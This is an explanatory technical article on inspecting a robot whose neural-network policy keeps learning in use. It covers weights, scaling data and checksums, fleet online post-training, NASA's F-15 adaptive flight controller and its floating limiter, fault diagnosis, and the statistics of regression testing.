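# Inspecting a learning robot after a test period: what its internal state can and cannot reveal

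## How a robot changes while it learns, and what an inspection examines

A learning robot's control program changes with experience. A conventional industrial robot repeats motions that an engineer specified in advance, so anyone can read its program to find out what it will do. A learning robot instead runs a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of internal numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. Training usually ends before the robot starts work, but some robot makers now let it continue in use. A robot that learns while it works is a different system at the end of a test period from the one that passed its approval tests.

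Inspecting a learning robot means finding out how it has changed, and whether the change is acceptable, before it runs again. Engineers have no single method for this and draw on flight testing, software testing, mathematical proof and the study of language models. These differ a good deal in what they can establish about a robot.

Suppose a warehouse buys a robot arm that picks goods out of bins and puts them into shipping boxes. When the safety team approved it, the arm succeeded in 95% of its attempts. It then learned on the job for two weeks, and the operator has stopped it for inspection. It has injured nobody and no fault light is on. The operator wants to know whether the approval still applies after this learning.

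### Policy, weights and activations

The arm's policy is the learned program that turns sensor readings into actions. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue carton in the box", and outputs robot movements. The network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. The two checkpoints that matter most for the picking arm are the one that passed the approval tests and the one in use when the operator stopped the arm. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish.

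Weights stay the same while the arm works unless training changes them. Activations are the values that pass through the network while it processes one input, and new ones replace them as soon as the next images arrive. Engineers can copy weights from a disk, but they have to run the network on some input to record its activations.

Post-training is further training of an already trained network. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the default form is supervised fine-tuning on the target robot, in which the network learns to copy example movements. Reinforcement learning from deployment, which adjusts the policy based on the results of its own attempts, has only recently become practical at scale.

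### What two weeks of learning may have changed

Learning changes the robot's weights, and engineers can read every weight in both checkpoints. They will find out little this way, because behaviour comes from an enormous number of multiplications taken together, and a single weight rarely stands for anything as definite as "grip harder".

Next to the weights sits a much smaller set of numbers that is easier to read and easier to forget. Networks train best when their inputs and outputs lie in a narrow range, so engineers rescale each joint movement to run from about −1 to +1, and software converts the network's outputs back into physical movements at the end. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, set out a common rule. For each joint, "low" and "high" are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in a reference dataset, and

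movement = low + (output + 1)/2 × (high − low).

If the range for one joint is −0.1 to +0.1 radians, an output of 0.5 moves the joint by 0.05 radians. If the software then recalculates the range from two weeks of new data and gets −0.2 to +0.2, the same output moves the joint by 0.1 radians, twice as far, even though no weight has changed. Further training can fit the weights to the new range, but skills learned before the recalculation may be distorted. Hong and colleagues compared five ways of handling the range on real one-armed and two-armed tasks. Their own method, which sets the range from eight calibration recordings before learning starts and keeps it fixed, scored highest in every sequence of tasks.

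Engineers can often check these ranges in minutes. The training framework *VLA Foundry* (2026), for instance, keeps them in a separate file named stats.json. Some networks also store scaling averages in their layers, and these can mislead anyone who compares the internal values of two versions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a case from a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Recalculating the stored averages changed none of the weights, but it increased the number of independent directions over which the network's internal values spread, by one measure, from 16.5 to 67.8. The recalculation was detectable from a counter stored with the averages, which was above 36,000 batches of data in the original checkpoints and at 224 or fewer in the recalculated ones.

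A robot may also store things outside the network, such as a map of the aisles, a list of where each product is, or records of earlier episodes that the policy consults. Engineers can read a map or a list directly, but a memory made up of strings of numbers produced by the network is about as hard to interpret as the weights.

Much of the data kept for training is video, which an inspector can watch directly, but its volume makes it hard to review. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots learning together. A typical phone-packing episode took up 1.58 gigabytes, and the fleet completed 9,834 episodes in one working day, or roughly 15 terabytes. The record also omits some of the episodes an inspector would most want to see, because when a robot's control process crashes in this system, the unfinished episode is lost.

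Settings are usually short text files, readable by anyone who knows which ones matter. *FluxVLA Engine* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checkpoint alone is not a robot system, and that projects differ in camera order, the number of past images the network receives, coordinate frames and the length of each planned movement. The platform therefore keeps the full configuration and preprocessing files with the weights. An operator who archived only the picking arm's weights may be unable to restore the system that was approved.

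The robot's hardware also changes. Gripper pads wear, joints loosen, and cameras get knocked a few millimetres out of place. No file records these changes unless an engineer measures them. Results from the 96-robot project suggest how much the individual machine can matter. Researchers tested each policy on two robots of the same model that had supplied no training data. One phone-charging policy succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts on one robot and 28 of 60 on the other, with identical weights. Most policies in the study had closer scores on the two robots, so chance may explain part of that gap. Still, a fall in the picking arm's success rate would not by itself show that learning caused it.

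### What a checksum can settle

The quickest test for change is a checksum, a short code that software computes from every byte of a file. For practical purposes, two files that differ anywhere have different checksums. If a file holds only weights and its checksum no longer matches the approved one, the weights have changed.

Comparing hashes of the weights is close to useless as an alarm for a robot that learns. One training step adjusts a large share of the trainable weights, mostly by tiny amounts, and changing the last decimal place of a single weight alters the hash as much as a complete retraining would. The engineers can conclude from a changed hash only that the arm learned something during the two weeks, which they already knew. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones measures the size of the change, but size is also a poor guide to how behaviour changed. The arm may behave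 as before after a large change in its weights, while a small one can turn a successful grasp into a miss.

Conversely, a checksum of the weights can match even when the robot's behaviour has changed. In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) took recorded demonstrations from a simulated robot benchmark, put the movements on the network's scale, and converted them back using either the correct range data or range data from a related dataset. All 28 replays succeeded with the correct ranges, but only 2 of 28 did with the wrong ones. The replays used fixed movements with no network in control, so the experiment does not show how far a policy that sees its own misses could correct for them, and Tai makes no claim about the safety of live robots. The narrower conclusion that scaling data and controller conventions are part of the policy seems secure, so a record of the approved system has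 to include them. Engineers can compare two sets of ranges with simple arithmetic before the arm moves.

### One update, from robot to cloud and back

In January 2026, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot published a detailed account of SOP (scalable online post-training), its system for robots that learn while in use. The announcement, AgiBot's *SOP* (2026), describes VLA models as "no longer frozen after training". The technical paper, *SOP* (2026), gives enough detail to follow a single update through the full cycle.

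1. Ten two-armed robots start with copies of one VLA. Four restock groceries, three fold laundry and three assemble boxes.
2. Each robot carries out an episode with the newest policy it has loaded. A person can take over when the robot is about to fail, and the recording then includes the correction.
3. At the end of the episode the robot uploads the whole recording to shared storage.
4. A training program in the cloud, the learner, trains one shared model on a mixture of new episodes and older human demonstrations. Each type of task gets an equal share. Within a task, new episodes make up between 20% and 80% of the mixture, and the share rises when the network's recent errors on them run high.
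5. Every 25 training steps the learner publishes new weights. The language part of the network stays frozen while the vision and movement parts change, and the robots receive only the necessary parts, about 780 megabytes.
6. The robots fetch the new weights, typically within seconds to tens of seconds, and load them between episodes, so that no recording mixes two policies.

*SOP* describes no test between the fifth step and the sixth, such as a trial run, a minimum score or a human sign-off. The only safeguard in the loop is the person who can take over. The researchers did measure success, but on the models produced at the end of training, where the best variant reached 94% to 98%. These experiments lasted about three hours and had people on hand, so they are not evidence that AgiBot sends updates to paying customers in the same way. They do show how little time a check would have if it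 had to keep pace with the learning.

Checksums are more useful for the frozen language part. Its code should match the approved version exactly, however long the robots have been learning, so a mismatch would be a serious warning sign.

The same paper uses a setting that changes a policy without changing its weights. In some runs the researchers trained with RECAP, a method from *π*₀.₆* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026). RECAP labels actions according to whether they turned out better than expected, and the network learns how likely each action is with and without the "better" label. A number called β then sets how strongly the policy favours the better actions. If an action is three times as likely with the label as without it, its probability is multiplied by 3 at β = 1 and by 9 at β = 2, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The robots collected their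 experience with β at 1.0, but the researchers evaluated the results with β between 1.5 and 2.5, so the test scores do not describe a robot that works with β at 1.0.

### Larger fleets and later systems

AgiBot followed SOP with LWD, short for learning while deploying. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports running it on 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks, including restocking shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. The final policy reached an average score of 0.95, with partial credit on the longer tasks. AgiBot's plain-language account, also titled *Learning while Deploying* (2026), presents deployment as a training loop. The learner sends out new weights every 50 training steps, and a robot had them loaded a median of 38 seconds after publication. Here too, the paper describes no test of new weights before use, and Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that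 their method does not explicitly model execution safety.

LWD learns from both failed and successful attempts. It does this by training additional networks to estimate how likely the current situation, or a proposed action, is to lead to success, and it uses those estimates to steer the policy. The additional networks stay in the cloud. If the picking arm worked this way, a copy of everything on the arm would omit the networks that steered its policy. LWD does help inspectors by storing the training data in numbered snapshots, so engineers can establish which episodes were available at a given training step.

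In the 96-robot system, even the policy runs in the cloud, and the robots receive only movement commands. Different versions of the policy may be controlling different robots at the same time, so every reply to a robot includes the version number of the policy that produced it. Without a log of those numbers, nobody could tell which version was controlling a robot when it dropped a box.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* also shows that learning can make a policy much worse. On a stool-assembly task, the starting policy succeeded in 63% of attempts, but after training on human corrections collected with a single robot, it succeeded in under 2%. The researchers suspect that this training fitted the policy to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Training with larger fleets mostly improved success rates, and using the full fleet of 96 robots raised success on phone packing from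 79% to 98%.

A picking arm that learns alone resembles the single robot more than the fleet. The stool-assembly tests used other robots, so the policy may have done far better on the robot where it learned. But in the warehouse, a policy that has adapted to the quirks of one gripper and one camera position could fail when a technician replaces the gripper or the camera.

### Continuous learning and periodic release

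The alternative is to keep the weights fixed while the robot works and update them in releases. In RECAP's standard form, engineers collect experience from the robots, train a new version offline, and redeploy it. Amin and colleagues report that a policy trained with RECAP folded laundry in real homes for hours at a time and assembled boxes in a factory, so a robot can learn from experience without its weights changing while it works.

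Wang and colleagues object that such cycles respond slowly when conditions change, and the SOP experiments provide some support for this objection. Three hours of learning on the robots raised one model's success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas an extra 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the same model's rate only from 58% to 61%.

Releases are easier for an inspector to work with than continuous learning. A release has a version number, can have a test record, and stays the same until the next one, while the previous version remains available. Under continuous learning, the system may replace an approved version within minutes, a difference that regulators also take into account. A compromise seems possible, in which the learner runs continuously but a checkpoint reaches the robots only after it passes a set of tests. This would bring back some of the delay that SOP's designers set out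 to remove.

### What the inspection has to answer

The engineers standing in front of the stopped picking arm have three questions to answer.

To find out what changed, inspectors need the approved and final versions of the robot's weights, scaling data, stored memories and settings, along with the training data and new measurements of the arm.

An unchanged success rate would not show that these changes have left the arm's behavior the same. The rate is only an estimate from a limited number of attempts, and the arm could still succeed 95% of the time but now crush the awkward cartons it used to leave in the bin.

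After the test period, the operator could run the arm in its current state, restore the approved checkpoint, or keep the arm switched off until someone finds and repairs a fault. This choice requires evidence about the arm and a decision, preferably made before the test period, about how much risk the warehouse will accept.

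## Flight records from a learning aircraft controller

In 2006, NASA test pilots flew a jet whose controller kept learning in the air. The part that learned had only 23 weights, and engineers could plot each one and name the input it multiplied. Nobody can do that with the picking arm's network. The jet is a historical case, but it shows how much an inspection can reveal when the learned state is small enough to read.

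The Intelligent Flight Control System project used an F-15 that NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California had heavily modified. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues write in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots who have managed to land damaged aircraft were usually very skilled and very lucky. The project was meant to help pilots make such landings with less need for either skill or luck.

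To imitate the damage, software could freeze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch (nose up or down) and roll. It could also alter the feedback to the canards, two small surfaces ahead of the main wing. With one stabilator frozen, pulling back on the stick produced half the usual pitching force and also rolled the aircraft.

### The control law

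A conventional part of the controller turned the pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces. A reference model, which is a formula for how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the stick, supplied the target. The gap between the target and the actual response was the tracking error, and the neural network learned a correction to reduce it. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, write the correction as

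U_ad = Wᵀ B_a.

U_ad is the network's command, which the controller adds to its own. B_a is a list of numbers called basis functions, which the software computes from sensor readings, control commands and a constant. W is the list of weights. The formula multiplies each basis function by its weight and adds the results.

In the general design, the software builds the basis functions by multiplying groups of inputs together. For example, the groups (1, a) and (1, b) give 1, a, b and ab. The version that flew in 2006 was simpler. It had seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw (nose left or right), each attached to one named input (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*).

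A second formula moves the weights:

Ẇ = −G (Z B_a + L |Z| W).

Ẇ is the rate at which the weights change. Z is the learning signal, which combines the current tracking error, its running total and its rate of change, and |Z| is the absolute value of Z. The adaptation gain, G, sets how fast the weights change. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero. Under a steady error and a steady input B_a, a weight stops growing when the two terms in the bracket cancel, at a size of B_a/L. For example, with an input of 0.5 and L at 0.25, the weight would settle at a size of 2. When Z is zero, both terms vanish and the weight keeps its latest value. The flight software applied the rule 80 times a second.

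Engineers call this design "direct adaptive", which, according to *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, means that the controller reduces the error without regard to its cause. Burken and Williams-Hayes mention that an earlier phase of the project needed estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamic properties, but the 2006 controller did not. Its weights therefore recorded how it had compensated for a problem, and an engineer still had to work out what the problem was.

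### What NASA saved

Whenever a pilot engaged the network, the research computer recorded a preset list of network signals to solid-state storage until the network disengaged. Engineers retrieved the file after the flight. A separate event log recorded the time of every mode change and error, so engineers could tell whether the network was active when something odd happened. In one extract, the research computer went from "disengaged" to "engaged" at 01:29:14 and switched to its neural-network mode at 01:30:09.

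In the control room, one display page showed the weights for each axis as moving charts and as a table, and engineers could scroll back to an event they had missed. The gains, dead zones and limits were in configuration files with checksums. Burken and Larson (2009) report in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the flight computers locked out the research mode if the checksum did not match on the files that held the safety monitors' settings.

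Engineers also replayed flights by feeding the recorded stick, pedal and throttle movements into a simulator and comparing the simulated flight with the real one. In Larson and colleagues' example, the left stabilator froze 7.5 seconds into the manoeuvre. The simulated motion and the network's pitch and roll commands closely matched those from the real flight. The yaw command matched less well, but it was very small, and yaw is hard to match even in a healthy aircraft.

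The simulation took only the pilot's inputs from the flight, so its network had to learn its own correction from simulated errors. A close match with the flight is therefore fairly strong evidence that the learning in that manoeuvre followed the known equations and that no unknown fault was involved. It is not evidence that the learned correction was good, because an accurate replay would reproduce a bad correction too.

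Replays also need a tolerance for rounding error. When the team ran the same test case on a desktop computer and on the flight hardware, the results never matched exactly, because the aircraft's data link rounded 64-bit numbers to 16 bits.

### Four weights that kept growing

Before flying an improved version of the controller, the team tested it in the simulator. In one test, whose evaluation card Larson and colleagues reproduce, an engineering pilot flew pitch captures, banked turns and 3 g turns at high and low dynamic pressure (the force of the oncoming air), with no damage inserted. The aircraft flew well, but yaw weights 1, 3, 4 and 6 kept growing throughout each test, and the yaw command grew with them. The weights stayed much smaller than one. When the pilot switched the network off, the aircraft yawed at no more than 0.7 degrees per second, and the sideways jolt was at most 0.08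 g, below the project pilots' limit of 0.5 g.

The reading showed that these four weights had not settled when the tests ended, and that removing their correction at that point was harmless. Whether they would have settled on a longer flight is unknown. The update rule changes a weight only while there is a learning signal, so steady growth suggests a small yaw error that the network was failing to remove. The card gives no cause for this error, but a slight bias in a simulated sensor could produce it, as could a mismatch between the controller's simplified aerodynamics and the simulator's.

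The L term and fixed limits on the weights made a runaway unlikely, but the engineers would have needed a much longer run, or a test with the four weights set at their limits, to show that the growth was harmless. Likewise, a slow trend in a robot's records is a reason for an inspector to extend the test, because its small size so far is weak evidence about where it will end.

### Tracing a bad roll response

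The weight records were most useful after the 2006 flights. Pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). In close formation flight with a frozen stabilator, learning did not consistently improve handling. Pitch control generally got better, but one of the two pilots, Pilot B, experienced a rolling oscillation in which his corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. He rated fine control in roll at 7 for two of the three stabilator settings. With the network off, he had rated fine control at 4 and 3 for the same settings.

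Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights recorded at the end of each formation task, held them constant in a simplified model of the aircraft, and calculated how the aircraft would roll in response to the stick. The two flights with the oscillation stood out from the other four. The engineers then changed one weight at a time in the model of one of these flights. Pitch weight 4 had grown to 0.33, and setting it to zero made the roll response look normal again.

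Deleting that weight would have been a poor repair because it fed a roll signal into the pitch control, which reduced the unwanted pitching that came with sideways stick movements. Without the weight, the pitching returned. Moving roll weight 1 from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 was a better repair. It restored the roll response with no apparent drawback.

The network had not made this change itself because the software ignored any error inside a dead zone, to keep the network from reacting to trivial errors. The engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw in simulated manoeuvres. The recorded learning signal for roll weight 1 showed that every roll error during the task fell inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone might have fixed the problem, but it could also have made the controller too sensitive.

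The engineers traced a pilot's complaint to an unhelpful weight and then to a setting. With only the final weights, and no record of the learning signal, they could have identified the weight but not why the network had failed to correct it.

The ratings can also mislead because pilots learn too. Pilot A first flew the frozen stabilator with the network off and gave it a 6 and a 5. On a later flight, with the network still off, he gave the same failure two better ratings, both 3s. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes conclude that the pilots had learned to fly with the failure, partly by moving the stick diagonally without noticing. With the network on, Pilot A again gave two 3s. Bomben and colleagues report that this was a marked improvement over the first flight without the network but no improvement over the second. Warehouse staff could likewise improve the arm's success rate by learning to place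 cartons where it can reach them.

### A later aircraft with readable parameters

Some learning controllers still have a small learned state. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes flight tests of one on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet, in 2022 and 2023. The controller starts with no model of the aircraft, estimates one during the flight, and uses it to learn how to follow commands. In 29 of the 36 trials, the response met the design specification. In two of the seven failures, the logs showed that the estimated model was inverted, and in one of these the controller's commands were inverted too.

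The team also compared what the controller had learned with the flaps and landing gear in different positions. They measured the difference between two tables of learned numbers as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The aircraft followed commands about equally well in each configuration, but the learned control policy changed much more, and it differed most from normal flight when the flaps were fully extended. In this case, the change was much clearer in the learned numbers than in the performance figures. The engineers wanted this change because the controller was adapting to a different aircraft shape, but they could not have determined that it was desirable from the size of the difference.

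### Why NASA limited the commands

To keep the pilots safe, the F-15 team relied on limiting what the network could command, not on reading its weights. The conventional controller ran on four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single research computer with no backup. Burken and Larson describe the working assumption that signals from this computer could go to an extreme at any time, which engineers call a hardover. The limits protect against both bad weights and broken hardware, and nobody has to predict what the network will learn.

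If the learned network disengaged, the aircraft's conventional control system took over as the fallback controller, a simpler controller that was checked separately. The pilots would accept a jolt of no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways during the switch. The loads on the airframe also had to stay within 80% of their design limit.

The original safety monitor disengaged the network when any measurement of the aircraft's motion left its permitted range. In a simulated nose-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, Larson and colleagues judged the response unacceptable, but the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

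The team responded with the floating limiter, which acts on the network's command before the aircraft has time to respond. It surrounds the command with a window that drifts slowly towards it. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter slows it to the drift rate, signals the network to stop learning and starts a timer, which runs for a tenth of a second in pitch. If the command is still at the edge when the timer runs out, the fallback controller takes over. A command that crosses a fixed outer boundary also ends the engagement. With the floating limiter in place, the same hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

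The slow drift matters because a damaged aircraft may need a large and lasting correction. That correction can build up gradually, whereas a hardover happens all at once, so the limiter can allow large commands and still stop sudden ones.

To test the limiter, the engineers simulated a manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. In one case with a canard fault, the peak was about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Loads on the forward fuselage stayed well below 80% of the design limit with the limiter and rose above 200% without it.

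The limiter was too strict in a few simulated runs with severe damage, disengaging the network almost immediately. These runs used scripted stick movements, and the engineers avoided the problem by replacing the scripts with recordings of human pilots, who compensated for the damage as they flew.

Burken and Larson report that the limiter disengaged the network 14 times. They do not say how many of these events stopped a dangerous command, how many interrupted a useful one, or how often pilots engaged the network, so the figure is not a failure rate. The limiter sent separate signals to the instruments for drift, timer and range violations, which would let an engineer sort the events by trigger.

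The team also considered a monitor that would calculate the loads on the airframe during flight, but the calculation needed more memory than the flight computer had, so engineers ran it on the ground. Bomben and colleagues concluded afterwards that the calculation would have been too inaccurate for an automatic monitor anyway.

### A stability proof and a measure of confidence

Larson and colleagues write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. Such a proof defines a quantity somewhat like energy and shows that it must fall whenever the error or the weights become too large. Two of the same engineers, Burken and Larson, were less positive in slides from April 2009, three months before NASA published the report with the guarantee. They wrote that the project had tried to prove stability for verification but that the attempt "was not conclusive".

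Neither document explains the difference. The proof may have held for the equations but not for the aircraft as built, which had dead zones, a limiter and a single research computer. A bound can also be too loose to be useful. The simulated aircraft that peaked at 10.5 g, for example, had a bounded response. According to the slides, verification for this project relied on limiting the size of the network's inputs to the flight controls.

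Gupta and Schumann, also at NASA, built a tool to estimate how far to trust the network at each moment, described in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*. It puts an error bar around the network's output that should contain the correct value with 95% probability. The tool uses a Bayesian method to estimate which other weights would also be plausible, given the training data so far and the current weights, and then how much the output would vary among them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the bar extends about 1.96 standard deviations either side of the output.

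Gupta and Schumann ran three F-15 simulations. With no damage, the bar widened a little while the network adapted and then narrowed. With a control surface stuck at either of two angles, the bar was much wider. In one of these two cases, the aircraft was close to its stability limit, the network's output oscillated widely, and the confidence was very low. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure. The bar widened at the failure and shrank as the network adapted.

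A wide bar is a good reason to investigate, but a narrow one is harder to interpret because it indicates that the network has settled, possibly on a poor correction. During the formation flights, the roll weights hardly changed once the task began because the dead zone blocked their learning, so the tool might well have shown high confidence while the pilot was fighting the oscillation.

### Separating a policy fault from other faults

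Suppose the picking arm drops a carton. The policy may have chosen a bad movement, a camera may have supplied a misleading image, a motor may have failed to carry out the command, or the carton may have been heavier than any the arm had handled before. An inspector needs a record of the policy's inputs, its outputs and the arm's actual movements to tell these explanations apart.

Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) define the problem formally in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*. They start with a series of observations from a run, the policy, and a simulator that predicts the result of each action. A function scores how consistent the observations are with the policy and simulator, from 0 to 1. A score at or below a chosen threshold means there is a fault to explain.

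A log is easiest to check when the policy always chooses the same action in the same state and that action always has the same result. An engineer can then go through the log step by step, using the policy to compute each action and the simulator to compute the next state. A mismatch with the log identifies an action that went wrong.

Diagnosis is harder when the policy or the world is partly random, the log has gaps, or the fault comes and goes. An intermittent fault may or may not occur at each step, so 20 steps allow about a million (2²⁰) possible histories. Natan and colleagues provide faulty runs from seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and playing Pong, for testing diagnostic methods.

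They take the policy and the simulator as given and look for faults in the executed actions. After two weeks of learning, the policy itself may be at fault, so the inspector also has to compare the final checkpoint with the approved one. The inspector can run the logged camera images and instruction through both, using each checkpoint's own scaling data. If only the final checkpoint produces the movement that dropped the carton, learning is the likely cause. If both produce it, the cause probably lies elsewhere, or the weakness was already in the approved checkpoint.

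Next, the inspector can compare the commanded movement with the movement the joint sensors measured. A large gap suggests a fault in a motor, a gearbox or a joint sensor. The inspector may need more than one reading. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses a history of observations because a single measurement cannot always identify an actuator failure. If the arm moved as commanded and the carton still fell, the inspector still needs to check the camera's view and the carton itself against independent measurements, such as a test image of a known object and a weighing scale.

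Sensor faults are hard to diagnose because the policy may be responding correctly to a wrong reading. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, looked for such faults in a simulated four-legged robot without examining the policy's internals. They fitted a simple formula to the policy's inputs and outputs. The formula splits each joint command into a regular walking rhythm and a correction, which is the sum of contributions from individual sensor inputs. When a correction was unusually large for that point in the stride, they added up each sensor's contributions to find which sensor had pushed it in the abnormal direction.

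The method identified the right sensor for 27 of 37 inserted faults, and repairing the reading raised successful walks from 259 to 429 out of 640. The team had chosen ten of the faults partly because an early version did well on them, so the true rate may be lower. A competing formula predicted the policy's normal actions equally well but identified only 5 of the 37, so an accurate imitation of a policy can be a poor tool for diagnosing it.

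The policy in these tests was frozen. On a robot that learns, the record of healthy behaviour would go out of date, and a monitor like this could flag new learning as a sensor fault unless engineers refitted the monitor for each checkpoint.

The simulator can be wrong too. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) tests a method for identifying which physical quantity in a simulator, such as a mass or a length, is incorrect. The method was right on all seven faults of this type, and it correctly named no quantity for seven other faults that no single quantity could explain. With noisy measurements, however, it could be right on as few as two out of seven. According to the paper, a procedure that always names its best candidate would find a fault in correct software every time. A robot inspection likewise needs "no fault found" as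 a possible result.

### What still works with billions of weights

Logs and replay carry over almost unchanged, because they depend on the network's inputs and outputs, not its size. The log must include the policy version, the images as the network received them, the scaling data and the commands. If the policy uses random numbers to choose its movements, the log must also include the starting value of the random sequence, or the replay will differ just because the random numbers do. Comparing two checkpoints on one logged image is easy, but replaying a whole episode is harder because a different movement changes what the camera would have seen next, and only a good simulator can supply those images.

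Reading each weight does not work for a VLA, because its weights, unlike pitch weight 4, are not each tied to one named signal. Engineers can still switch off parts of a large network and see what changes, but they first need a way to choose the parts. Methods for reading activations are meant to provide one.

The full confidence calculation is also impractical for large networks, which need rougher estimates. It requires a table of how the weights' uncertainties depend on each other, with one row and one column per weight. This table has 100 entries for the F-15's ten yaw weights, but would have nine billion billion for a network with three billion weights.

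Limits on commands remain practical at any size. *CAPABLE* (2026) describes a design that resembles the F-15's. A VLA stays frozen while a small additional network learns to compensate for faulty joints. The additional network can change each arm command by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it cannot affect the gripper. But if each command is a small displacement, 50 corrections in one direction can still add up to a large error in the arm's position. The floating limiter used a timer to handle persistent corrections, and a robot would need something similar.

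The F-15's fallback is harder to copy. When its network disengaged, the pilot still had a complete conventional controller that could fly the aircraft home. The picking arm's VLA produces all of the arm's behaviour, and there is no conventional program to pick the cartons in its place. For most such robots the fallback can only be a controlled stop, which is safe for an arm above an empty bin but less obviously safe for one holding a heavy carton over a person's hands.

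## Repeating tasks to find changes in behaviour

The picking arm has billions of weights, too many to read one by one, but its behaviour is easy to observe. The most direct check on its two weeks of learning is to run the approved checkpoint and the final one on the same tasks, under the same conditions, and count how often each succeeds. The engineers are looking for regressions, which are things the earlier version did correctly and the later version does not.

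Learning, worn hardware or different lighting could each make the final checkpoint score below the 95% in the approval file. Rerunning the approved checkpoint with its own scaling data and settings helps separate these causes. If it now scores only 88%, a similar score from the final checkpoint is no evidence that learning did any harm.

### Making the comparison fair

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) is a good model for this kind of test. The researchers tested whether policies trained first on many tasks do better than policies trained on one. They ran 1,800 controlled attempts on real robots and many more in simulation, usually 50 real or 200 simulated attempts for each policy on each task.

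The real attempts were grouped into bundles. In each bundle, every policy made one attempt from the same starting arrangement of objects, in random order. The person running the robot did not know which policy was in control. To restore the arrangement between attempts, this person moved the objects until the live camera image matched an overlaid image of the desired scene.

Running the old and new versions in random order protects the comparison from changes during the day. If the old version always ran in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, low sun through the loading door could make the new version look worse. Testers who know which version is running might give the one they prefer a few more seconds to finish a grasp, so the version is hidden from them.

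The testers also need success criteria written down beforehand, including a time limit. In the Toyota study, policies turned a mug upright more often on the real robot than in simulation, the opposite of what the researchers expected. An operator decided when to end each attempt on the real robot, whereas the simulator stopped at a fixed time. When the researchers cut the real recordings off at the simulator's limit, the real success rate was similarly low.

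For the picking arm, success might mean placing the right carton in the right box, undamaged, within 30 seconds. Crushed goods and cartons thrown outside the bin belong on a separate list of serious failures, because an arm can succeed more often and still do more damage.

Even careful testers sometimes record the wrong result. Other staff at Toyota rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them. That error rate matters little for a policy that succeeds half the time, which was the difficulty the researchers aimed for. But if an arm fails in 5% of attempts, there would be nearly half as many labelling errors as failures, so the warehouse should keep video of every attempt and have a second person check it.

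The researchers also found an error in how they had rescaled the training data, but only after finishing the evaluations. Blind, randomised trials measure how well a policy works with any faults it has, but may not reveal those faults.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the approved checkpoint still succeeds in 95% of attempts and the final one in only 90%. The warehouse would want to know that the failure rate had doubled, but both measured rates will differ from the true ones by chance.

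An attempt that succeeds with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the old version and 0.09 for the new one. With n attempts per version, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates, meaning its typical random error, is √(0.1375/n). By convention, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which limits false alarms to 5%. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

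0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.1375/n), so n = 2.8² × 0.1375/0.05² ≈ 430.

That is about 430 attempts per version, or 860 altogether. At one attempt a minute, the test would take more than 14 hours, and someone would have to keep refilling the bin. With 50 attempts per version, a common number in robot research, the test would miss a decline of this size more than 80% of the time.

Larger falls are much easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140 attempts per version, and a fall from 95% to 75% takes fewer than 50. Engineers don't know the size of the fall in advance, so they don't know how many attempts they need. Testing until the answer looks clear makes an ordinary statistical test unreliable, because each extra look at the results is another chance to mistake a lucky or unlucky streak for a real difference.

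*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that lets engineers check the results after every pair of attempts. The engineers choose a false-alarm rate and a maximum number of attempts beforehand. After each pair, the number of successes for each version and the number of attempts so far determine whether the test stops in favour of one version or continues. Its stopping rules keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole sequence below the chosen rate. In simulations, applying an ordinary test repeatedly produced false alarms at more than the chosen rate.

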